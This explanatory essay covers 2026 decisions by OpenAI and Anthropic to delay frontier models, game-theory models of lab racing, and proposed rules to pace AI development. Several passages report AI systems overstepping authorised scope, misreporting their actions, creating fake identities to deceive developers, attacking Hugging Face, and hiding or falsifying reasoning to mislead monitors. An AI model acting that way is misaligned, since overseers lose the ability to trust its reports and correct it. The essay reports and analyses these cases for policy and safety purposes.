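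Three days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October, and that people expected a big improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

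GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model had become more persistent, which helps an agent finish a hard task but can also lead it to work around a restriction instead of stopping.

The two faults are worse together. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority in 1% of tasks and fails to report a fifth of those cases. In 10,000 tasks, its users will miss 20 violations. If both rates double, users will miss 80. An agent that oversteps but reports it gives people a chance to undo the damage.

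OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which it had released at the beginning of September. At that release, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorized scope. But on the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive developers and sending malicious code to open-source projects.

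Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that GPT-6 Astra often appeared to know it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk of AISI still found the behavior concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had said were real. OpenAI's tests and AISI's tests gave different impressions of the same model. The value of a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one depends on how good the last model was and how well the tests compare the two.

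Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. The company had failed to contain its models and had been slow to disclose incidents. Rivals might also take advantage of its delay. The timing was bad for OpenAI, which held its annual developer conference the next day, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Some people would suspect that the delay was a publicity stunt, but Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

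Some news reports called the decision a cancellation, and others called it a delay. OpenAI dropped the launch but planned to keep using the same base model, the network that pretraining produces, to build later versions of GPT-6. By November it was selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the same series. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new top model.

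Good safety results for GPT-6.2 Astra would not prove that the wait produced them. OpenAI may have used the extra time to fix the faults, but it may also have made changes it had already planned. To find out, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI changed and how GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the two evaluations that caused the trouble. They could start with the sections on deception and internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model.

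### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's best-known delay concerns a model it has not yet trained, whereas OpenAI held back one it had already tested. On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym).

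The delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Doing the security work first makes sense, because someone who steals the weights can use the model whatever Anthropic later decides about release. Anthropic may wait longer if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," in a statement Johnson quotes.

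Anthropic also restricted models that already existed. The pause in general releases was to last until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. The limits on its staff's use of one model gave it time to continue testing and strengthen its monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

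Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a complete six-week stop would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. Delaying pretraining should use up less, because Anthropic can keep improving its current models in the meantime.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post objected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its time and chips on post-training anyway, so it could describe a normal part of its schedule as a pause. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such a trick, since Amodei had made the claim so publicly. Amodei's announcement alone can't settle the question, but an auditor could settle it by checking whether Anthropic had reserved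 chips for a November run and what it used them for instead.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were moving from the teams that build models. These moves are better evidence of a change in priorities than the date is, because they take skilled people away from making the next model more capable.

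Many critics object to the goal of AI development as well as its speed. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts its own interests, but argues that its standards are still far too low for superintelligence. If he is right, six weeks of work toward Anthropic's standards will not make the next model safe enough. Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

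Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the six-week delay to cost the company much, but it doesn't show that they reward caution. Some may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful. Rumors that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend and may also have moved the price. A low expected cost makes the delay less of a sacrifice, but a delay can make a model safer without hurting the company.

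### The gap between internal and public models

A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it every day. The table shows what each of these decisions stopped and what the company could still do.

| Decision in 2026 | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Training of frontier models | Sales and internal use of existing models |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Riskier reinforcement learning and some security tests | Other training, sales and internal use |
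| OpenAI, September 25 | Training of its latest models | Sales and internal use of existing models |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal use and work on later versions |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Post-training and use of existing models |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Training and internal use |
| Anthropic, by November | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited internal use |

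If a company stops releasing models but keeps training them, the gap between its best model and the public's widens. Suppose it finishes a model every two months, each 10% better than the last at some skill, and normally releases each one two months later. The public is then always one model behind. If the company pauses releases for six months, the public ends up four models behind, and the company's best model is 46% better than the latest one it has released.

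*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely. Some results from unreleased models have been made public, including an Anthropic mathematician's use of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

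Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk. Their accounts are strong evidence that the companies are having this argument, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are. Some of the sources think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and release only products built with them.

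That proposal would make misuse by customers harder, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Keeping a model internal also prevents outside researchers from looking for faults in it, and regulators may not know what it can do.

Time alone may not make these models easier to judge. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, running the same test for another month will mostly produce more good behavior in tests. The company needs to use that month to develop better ways to observe the model.

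### Judging a delay from outside

As with a staged release, a company should set in advance the criteria for ending a delay. OpenAI named the two evaluations that went badly and said the result was below "the bar", but that doesn't tell outsiders where the bar was. Anthropic's condition for January is that Anthropic itself should be satisfied, which almost any result could meet. A better criterion would be that the new model oversteps its authority in no more than 10 of 1,000 specified tasks.

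Even that criterion is easy to pass by luck if the company keeps trying. A model with a true rate of 14 in 1,000, well over the limit, still has about an 18% chance of passing a single test. If the company tests five equally bad checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. The company should therefore publish how many versions it tested and run a fresh test on the one it chooses.

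Somebody also has to be able to stop the launch. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that people at OpenAI could do so at least once, when it was expensive. But employees at several companies told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to its employees'. This should make a bad result harder to hide, but the evaluators cannot block a release. A safety chief whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date, and who can take a disagreement to the board, would have a better chance of making a refusal last.

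The length of a delay should match the work it is for. Six weeks may be enough to tighten access to the model's weights or retrain a classifier, but probably not to solve alignment. An outsider can ask what the company will do in the extra time, who will do it and why the work requires a delay. If the company moves no staff and starts no new work, it may be waiting for chips, or for a rival to release first.

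Limits on internal use are particularly important for an agent that oversteps its authority, because it will do so first on the company's own network. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research on making future models more capable, so other staff can use the new model sooner. A company could also publish how many employees have access, which systems the model can reach and whether it can act without approval. Outsiders would learn more about the remaining danger from these details than from a launch date.

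When the wait ends, the company should publish what it found, including anything it failed to fix. If Anthropic begins pretraining in January, it could describe the security standard it has reached and let the evaluators inside the company confirm it, since the start date alone would show only that the six weeks were over.

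## Whether rivals can keep a slower pace without being forced

No rival promised to wait when Anthropic postponed its training run, although the heads of competing companies say they would like to slow down together. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

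Two economic models from autumn 2026 differ on whether such companies could slow down without an enforcer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that two profit-seeking firms sometimes can. The economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that three labs keep racing unless a common rule binds them all or they share everything they discover. Much of the difference arises because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, while Gan assumes that labs choose a speed once and keep it.

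### Two firms and a moving safety line

Each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is as fast as possible. Safety knowledge advances at a speed g, between 0 and 1, that the firms can't change. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and the hazard rate then stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger depends only on the leader's position, so a firm that stays behind faces the same risk as the leader.

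A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at a rate of e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Pacing means both firms advance at speed g, which keeps them exactly level with safety, and racing means both advance at speed 1.

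Suppose that r is 10% a year, α − β is 4% and g is 0.5, and that the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, their profits grow by half of 4%, or 2% a year, without danger. If a firm's current yearly profit is 1, its future profits are then worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5. If both race, profits grow by 4% a year but may end at any moment. With a constant hazard rate λ, they are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + λ), which is 16.7 with no hazard, 12.5 with a hazard of 2% a year, and 9.1 with a hazard of 5%.

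Pacing can last only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by abandoning it alone. The table adds the assumption that α is 12% and β is 8%.

| Hazard per year while racing | Each firm's value if both pace | Each firm's value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 16.7 | Only racing |
| 2% | 12.5 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing |
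| 8% | 12.5 | 7.1 | Only pacing |

The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β), or 2% in this example. Below it, a firm that races gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does, so it won't accept 12.5. The upper boundary is (1 − g)α, or 6%. If the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the safety line worth the same.

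When the hazard is above 6%, racing in every situation no longer makes sense for a firm that is in the lead and level with safety. By slowing to speed g, the firm keeps the whole industry safe until its rival catches up. At a hazard of 8%, a firm with a very large lead gets 8.3 from pacing and 7.1 from racing, even if its rival always races. One firm's restraint can therefore be worthwhile, but only if that firm is the one creating the danger.

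Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.75, the boundaries fall to 1% and 3%, because firms that keep level with safety give up less growth. Faster profit growth makes pacing harder. If racing raised both firms' profits by 30% a year instead of 4%, with g still at 0.5, the lower boundary would be 15% a year. Executives in a booming industry may therefore have to expect great danger before pacing pays.

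### Why firms may race even when pacing pays more

At a hazard of 5%, both firms would be better off if both paced, but that alone doesn't make pacing an equilibrium. The table gives a firm's value in each case if each firm had to choose its speed permanently, without being able to respond to the other.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The firm paces | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| The firm races | 14.3 | 9.1 |

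Rival firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because if only one slows its deployment, it loses business to the other and still faces the danger.

The result changes when the firms can respond to each other. If each firm paces for as long as the other does and races forever once the other speeds up, a firm that speeds up first can expect 9.1 instead of 14.3. It would do better by pacing, which yields 12.5. When each firm sees the other's moves immediately, pacing is an equilibrium exactly when it is worth at least as much as racing, which in this example means a hazard of 2% or more.

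However, the firms can get stuck in a race. If each expects the other to race whatever happens, each would get 5.9 by slowing down instead of 9.1 by racing. Between 2% and 6%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Public statements like Hassabis's could affect that outcome, but only if rivals believe them enough to act on them.

Rivals that would have accepted a slower pace early on may reject it once they are far ahead of safety. Two tied firms that are already ahead would have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. At a hazard of 5%, waiting is worth more than racing only if safety would catch up within about 5.9 years. If it would take longer, the firms race on, even though they would have paced if they had started level with safety.

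Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster. If executives also cared about the harm to everyone else, firms would be willing to keep a slower pace even when the hazard was lower.

### When a rival's best model is hidden

A firm can respond only to what it sees, and companies use some of their best AI models internally before releasing them. In another version of the model, rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys the result, after a fixed delay. Until then, a firm that secretly speeds up faces a rival that is still keeping the slower pace. By the time the rival finds out, the first firm has a lead it can keep.

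With the numbers above and a hazard of 5%, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 15 years. At 3% the limit is 3.4 years, and at 2.2% it is less than eight months. Hidden capability harms cooperation most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Above 6%, pacing can survive any delay, because neither rival would gain by racing alone, even if the other never responded. But mutual racing also remains a possible outcome whenever there is any delay, however high the hazard.

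OpenAI had some version of o3 for almost four months before releasing it. In this example, a delay that long would prevent pacing only at hazards between 2% and about 2.1%. That range is probably too narrow, because it is based on the assumptions that a hidden system creates no danger before deployment and doesn't speed up research on its successor. But the AI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and companies already use internal models for research.

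Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR that works inside the company. Each firm would then know that if it sped up, its rival would notice and respond quickly. For this to work, the evaluator would have to report how capable the internal models are as well as whether they are safe.

But more information doesn't always help. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart after stopping and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. If the delay tends to be too long, a firm that stops first falls too far behind before its rival can follow. Both firms may then keep racing forever, even though they would rather stop together.

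The analysis also covers firms that fear their rival would never stop. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average to reach the other firm, two willing firms can both stop immediately, because waiting to check on each other would be too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, one firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow.

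In that example, moderately good monitoring is worse than poor monitoring. The example assumes an extreme hazard, with a disaster more likely than not within a year of racing, so its particular delays are a poor guide to real policy. But the temptation to wait for proof is realistic. If a company says it will slow down only after confirming that its rivals have, it can't be the first to slow down.

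### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

Gan's three labs go through what he calls a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable, then uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all three.

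The value of a month is the net reduction in danger from waiting one more month. When the labs devote half their computing power to capability research, the extra safety knowledge adds about 11% to this value and the longer exposure to existing models subtracts just under 3%, leaving about 8.3%. These percentages are measured in cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard rates over time. A cumulative hazard of 12% means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

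To see whether a lab would accept another month of delay, suppose that a month's delay by all N labs is worth V in reduced danger. If each lab creates an equal share of the danger, a lab that delays alone reduces it by only V/N.

On the other hand, the lab loses r, which Gan sets at 0.25%, by receiving its payoff a month later. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. If three labs finish together, each has a 33.3% chance of winning. If one finishes a month before the other two, its chance rises to 35%.

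The prize is worth three times as much as the business each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. If that business is worth 1, a lab with a one-in-three chance of the prize has an expected total of 2. Raising its chance by 1.67 percentage points adds 0.05, or 2.5%. In general, the proportional gain is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half.

The lab therefore accepts the delay if

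V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, which for three labs is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month. Gan rounds this to 8.3%.

If a common rule delays all three labs together, no lab's chance of winning the prize changes, and the danger falls by the whole of V. The labs are then jointly better off as long as V is at least r, which is 0.25% a month. For a lab to delay alone while the others race, V would have to be 33 times as high. If a month's delay were worth 5%, for example, a lab acting alone would refuse because it would count a benefit of only 1.67% against a loss of 2.75%. Under the common rule, the three labs together would gain 5% and lose 0.25%.

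### How much a common rule could change

The table gives Gan's main results. The common rule sets the same research share for all labs, chosen to maximize the labs' combined value without counting harm to anyone else.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
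| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, with no advantage in winning the prize from speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A one-year delay achieves about 40% of the risk reduction that the full common rule does. This matters because a one-year delay is far easier to imagine than one of more than four years.

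Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that racing labs would devote 50% of their computing power to research. The model therefore isn't evidence that real labs race this fast or face this much danger, but it can show how a common rule would change the outcome if they did.

When Gan lowers the racing risk to 25%, the common rule reduces that risk to 3.8%. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the rule. Labs that race still move too fast for their own good, but they have less to gain by slowing down.

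The 69 months also depend on computing power doubling every six months throughout. By the end, the labs would have almost 3,000 times as much as they started with, so even a tiny share of it would support a lot of research. Investors might not pay for that growth if the models the labs could sell were barely improving.

The assumption about safety research is even more important. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the usual level removes 64% of the danger from every later model. If waiting produced no safety knowledge, slowing down would only add risk by prolonging exposure to dangerous systems. A month of delay would then have negative value at every speed in the model, and even the common rule would not slow the labs. This supports Amodei's view that a delay needs a purpose, and it means researchers' progress during a slowdown is a better measure of success than its length.

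Racing labs go too fast because they compete for a prize and because each takes account of only a third of the danger it creates. How much the contest contributes to the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan first stops speed from affecting who wins, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab take account of all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap.

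The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every reason to hurry, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the problem, or 44% in the scenario with a 25% risk, so a claim that it causes 91% would be misleading.

This affects which policies look most useful. Sharing the winner's profits would weaken the contest, while liability would make a lab account for more of the danger it creates. Removing the contest slows the labs more in the 75% scenario, whereas making each lab account for all the danger it creates slows them more in the 25% scenario.

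### One lab slowing down alone

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three labs slows down and the other two choose their best response.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if it slows alone | Chance if all three adopt its share | Part of the common rule's benefit it achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
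| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In this scenario, a single lab that slowed to 0.06% would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, partly because its rivals would slow down too. But it would finish about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%.

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals' chances improve, and they may respond by relaxing or by trying harder to secure the prize. In Gan's model, they slow down if the prize is large enough compared with the business they keep anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. The model's baseline is exactly at the boundary, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' speed. A company should therefore have some reason beyond its own slowdown to expect others to follow.

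A promise by all three labs to adopt the slow pace would also fail in this model. At that pace, V is 0.25% a month, far below the racing hurdle, so each lab would gain by breaking its promise. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for safety audits but doesn't limit companies' speed.

### Publishing every finding immediately

If each lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the common rule's pace without any limit on speed. They would advance together from the same knowledge, so a lab that did more research would speed up its rivals as much as itself and gain no advantage.

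Immediate publication also makes a lab take account of all the danger its research adds. If one of three labs increases its research, the shared frontier moves a third as far as it would if all three made the same increase, adding a third as much danger and saving a third as much time. Each lab therefore faces the same trade-off between danger and time as the whole industry, and wants to slow down until V equals r.

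Such complete openness is unrealistic. A company that waits months to publish a finished model's weights has a head start until then, and it may never publish the methods it used to produce the model. Gan notes that such delays and secrets would bring back part of the race, and that publication would also help foreign competitors. His model defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out criminals who might use the published findings. Immediate publication could increase the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons even if it slowed research.

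### Where the two models disagree

Firms can keep a slower pace voluntarily in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Gan's. This difference comes partly from the models' assumptions. Gan's labs choose their speed only once, so they cannot punish a rival for breaking a promise. His result therefore doesn't show that companies watching each other over several years would fail to cooperate, and he acknowledges that the ability to respond could change the outcome. But Fudenberg and Koh's main result covers only two firms that see each other's progress immediately, while the frontier has more than two companies, and they have models their rivals can't see.

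The models also differ on the effect of better safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favors pacing because firms can grow faster without leaving the safe zone. In Gan's model, labs use part of the extra safety to go faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if they had kept their old speed. If every lab instead uses 25% of its computing power for safety, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be about 4%.

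This disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether there is a known safe level of capability. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know exactly where that level is and face no danger below it. In Gan's model, some danger remains at every level, and labs keep trading it against speed. Real developers are closer to Gan's labs in this respect. OpenAI and AISI, for example, got different impressions of GPT-6 Astra's safety from their tests. If companies agreed on tests that a model had to pass before anyone built a stronger one, they would have something closer to Fudenberg and Koh's safe level, and it would be easier to see who had exceeded it.

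The two models also differ in what firms need to share. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, firms need to know how capable a rival's AI is so that they can respond. The labs in Gan's model can't respond, so knowing a rival's position wouldn't slow them, and they have to share their discoveries instead. For real companies that can change their plans, reporting capabilities seems a more practical place to start than sharing discoveries, because it reveals much less to competitors and criminals.

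### A racing rival abroad

Even a common rule for every lab in one country may not be enough. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and develops as fast as it can. If the leading country's labs adopt the 0.06% share that looked best without one, the rival overtakes them after about 13.6 months, long before the 69 months are over.

The leading labs need a research share of at least 0.85% to stay ahead until they complete the takeoff. At that share, the worldwide chance of catastrophe is 72%, compared with 80% if both countries race. A share of 2.5% lowers the risk to 57%, because the leading country finishes sooner and the foreign labs have less time to cause a disaster. The foreign labs account for 33 percentage points of that 57%. These figures assume that the danger ends as soon as either country completes the takeoff.

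The leading country can reduce the risk to 41% by using 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety. The common rule reduced the risk to 6% when there was no foreign rival, but the leading country can't get that low because its rule doesn't slow the labs abroad.

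## Setting a common pace by agreement or law

A common rule can be an agreement among companies, a law or a treaty. By early December 2026, six US companies had signed a voluntary safety accord, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and the United States and China had agreed to hold talks. None of this yet limits how fast anyone may develop AI. These approaches differ in what they would limit, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

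### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. He also feared what a more capable swarm of agents could do if it were as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face. He thought every frontier company should act as if its own agents had carried out the attack, because similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

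Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each frontier company and have nearly the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and asked governments to require it of other companies. In the next step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei adds that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

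Evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, but they could show each company whether its rivals were keeping to a limit.

### What the other companies endorsed

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly said they agreed with Amodei's assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* gives some executives' responses in more detail. Altman called embedded evaluators "a great idea, and we will do the same," which committed OpenAI to the evaluators but not to a slower pace. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "the direction is correct" but that parts of the plan needed another look. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported independent evaluators but wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster.

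None of these statements includes a speed, a date or a condition for slowing down. An executive can sincerely think the industry is moving too fast and still wait for everyone else to slow down first. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, disagreed.

More than 1,300 people, including former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier," which asked for slower progress but not a halt. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Ball as saying that most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. This is possible if AI is speeding up its own development. For example, if models now gain 10 points a year on some scale and would soon gain 40 without a limit, a limit of 20 would halve that future rate, and progress would still be twice as fast as now.

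The signers therefore want something very different from a pause, though opponents often argue as if they had asked for one. They also left whoever writes the rule with the difficult task of getting people to agree on a scale, without which a limit of 20 points means little.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord isn't only about systems far more capable than people.

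Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that the accord asks of each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
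2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it creates no legal requirements and has no penalty for ignoring it. He planned to name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to monitor the whole effort, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

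The accord doesn't limit speed. A company could train models twice as fast as before and still comply if its controls worked. An audit might slow the company down by finding a fault that takes weeks to fix, but the four layers don't require it to stop training in the meantime. Huang, who had opposed a slowdown earlier that month, could still sign the accord.

According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the administration argues that working with AI companies is better than regulating them, a preference Vice President JD Vance praised at the signing. Trump expects "unbelievable growth" from AI and has promised not to stifle it. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

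There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Companies can begin voluntary audits immediately, whereas Congress may need years to pass a law and an agency more time to apply it. The companies also understand their systems better than legislators do, and early audits could show which checks are worth requiring. Amodei called the accord only "a start," and the accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

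The case is much weaker if the audits are undemanding. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that each company can set the scope of its own oversight. It could, for example, ask an auditor to check whether staff followed the company's procedures but not whether those procedures were good enough. A company can also withdraw from voluntary checks. White notes that Anthropic, which had just called for more outside evaluation, decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing.

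### Five principles for a law

On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei outlined a law that would replace some of these promises with requirements. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarizes the law's five principles.

A company would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when it began training the model, when it began using it internally, and before releasing it. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The law would also set capability thresholds, and no model could be trained or deployed past one until safety and security had improved to match.

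The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law and Anthropic's own 14-day experiment would both limit how fast AI can improve itself. If each generation of models has to wait 14 days before it helps build the next, a company can complete at most 26 generations a year, however fast its research becomes. A 60-day wait lowers the maximum to six, and a 90-day wait lowers it to four.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that 14 days is far too short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, and likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six of the 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment would then add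 only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the law would add about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

These totals are upper limits, because a company can continue other research while it waits. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable." Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

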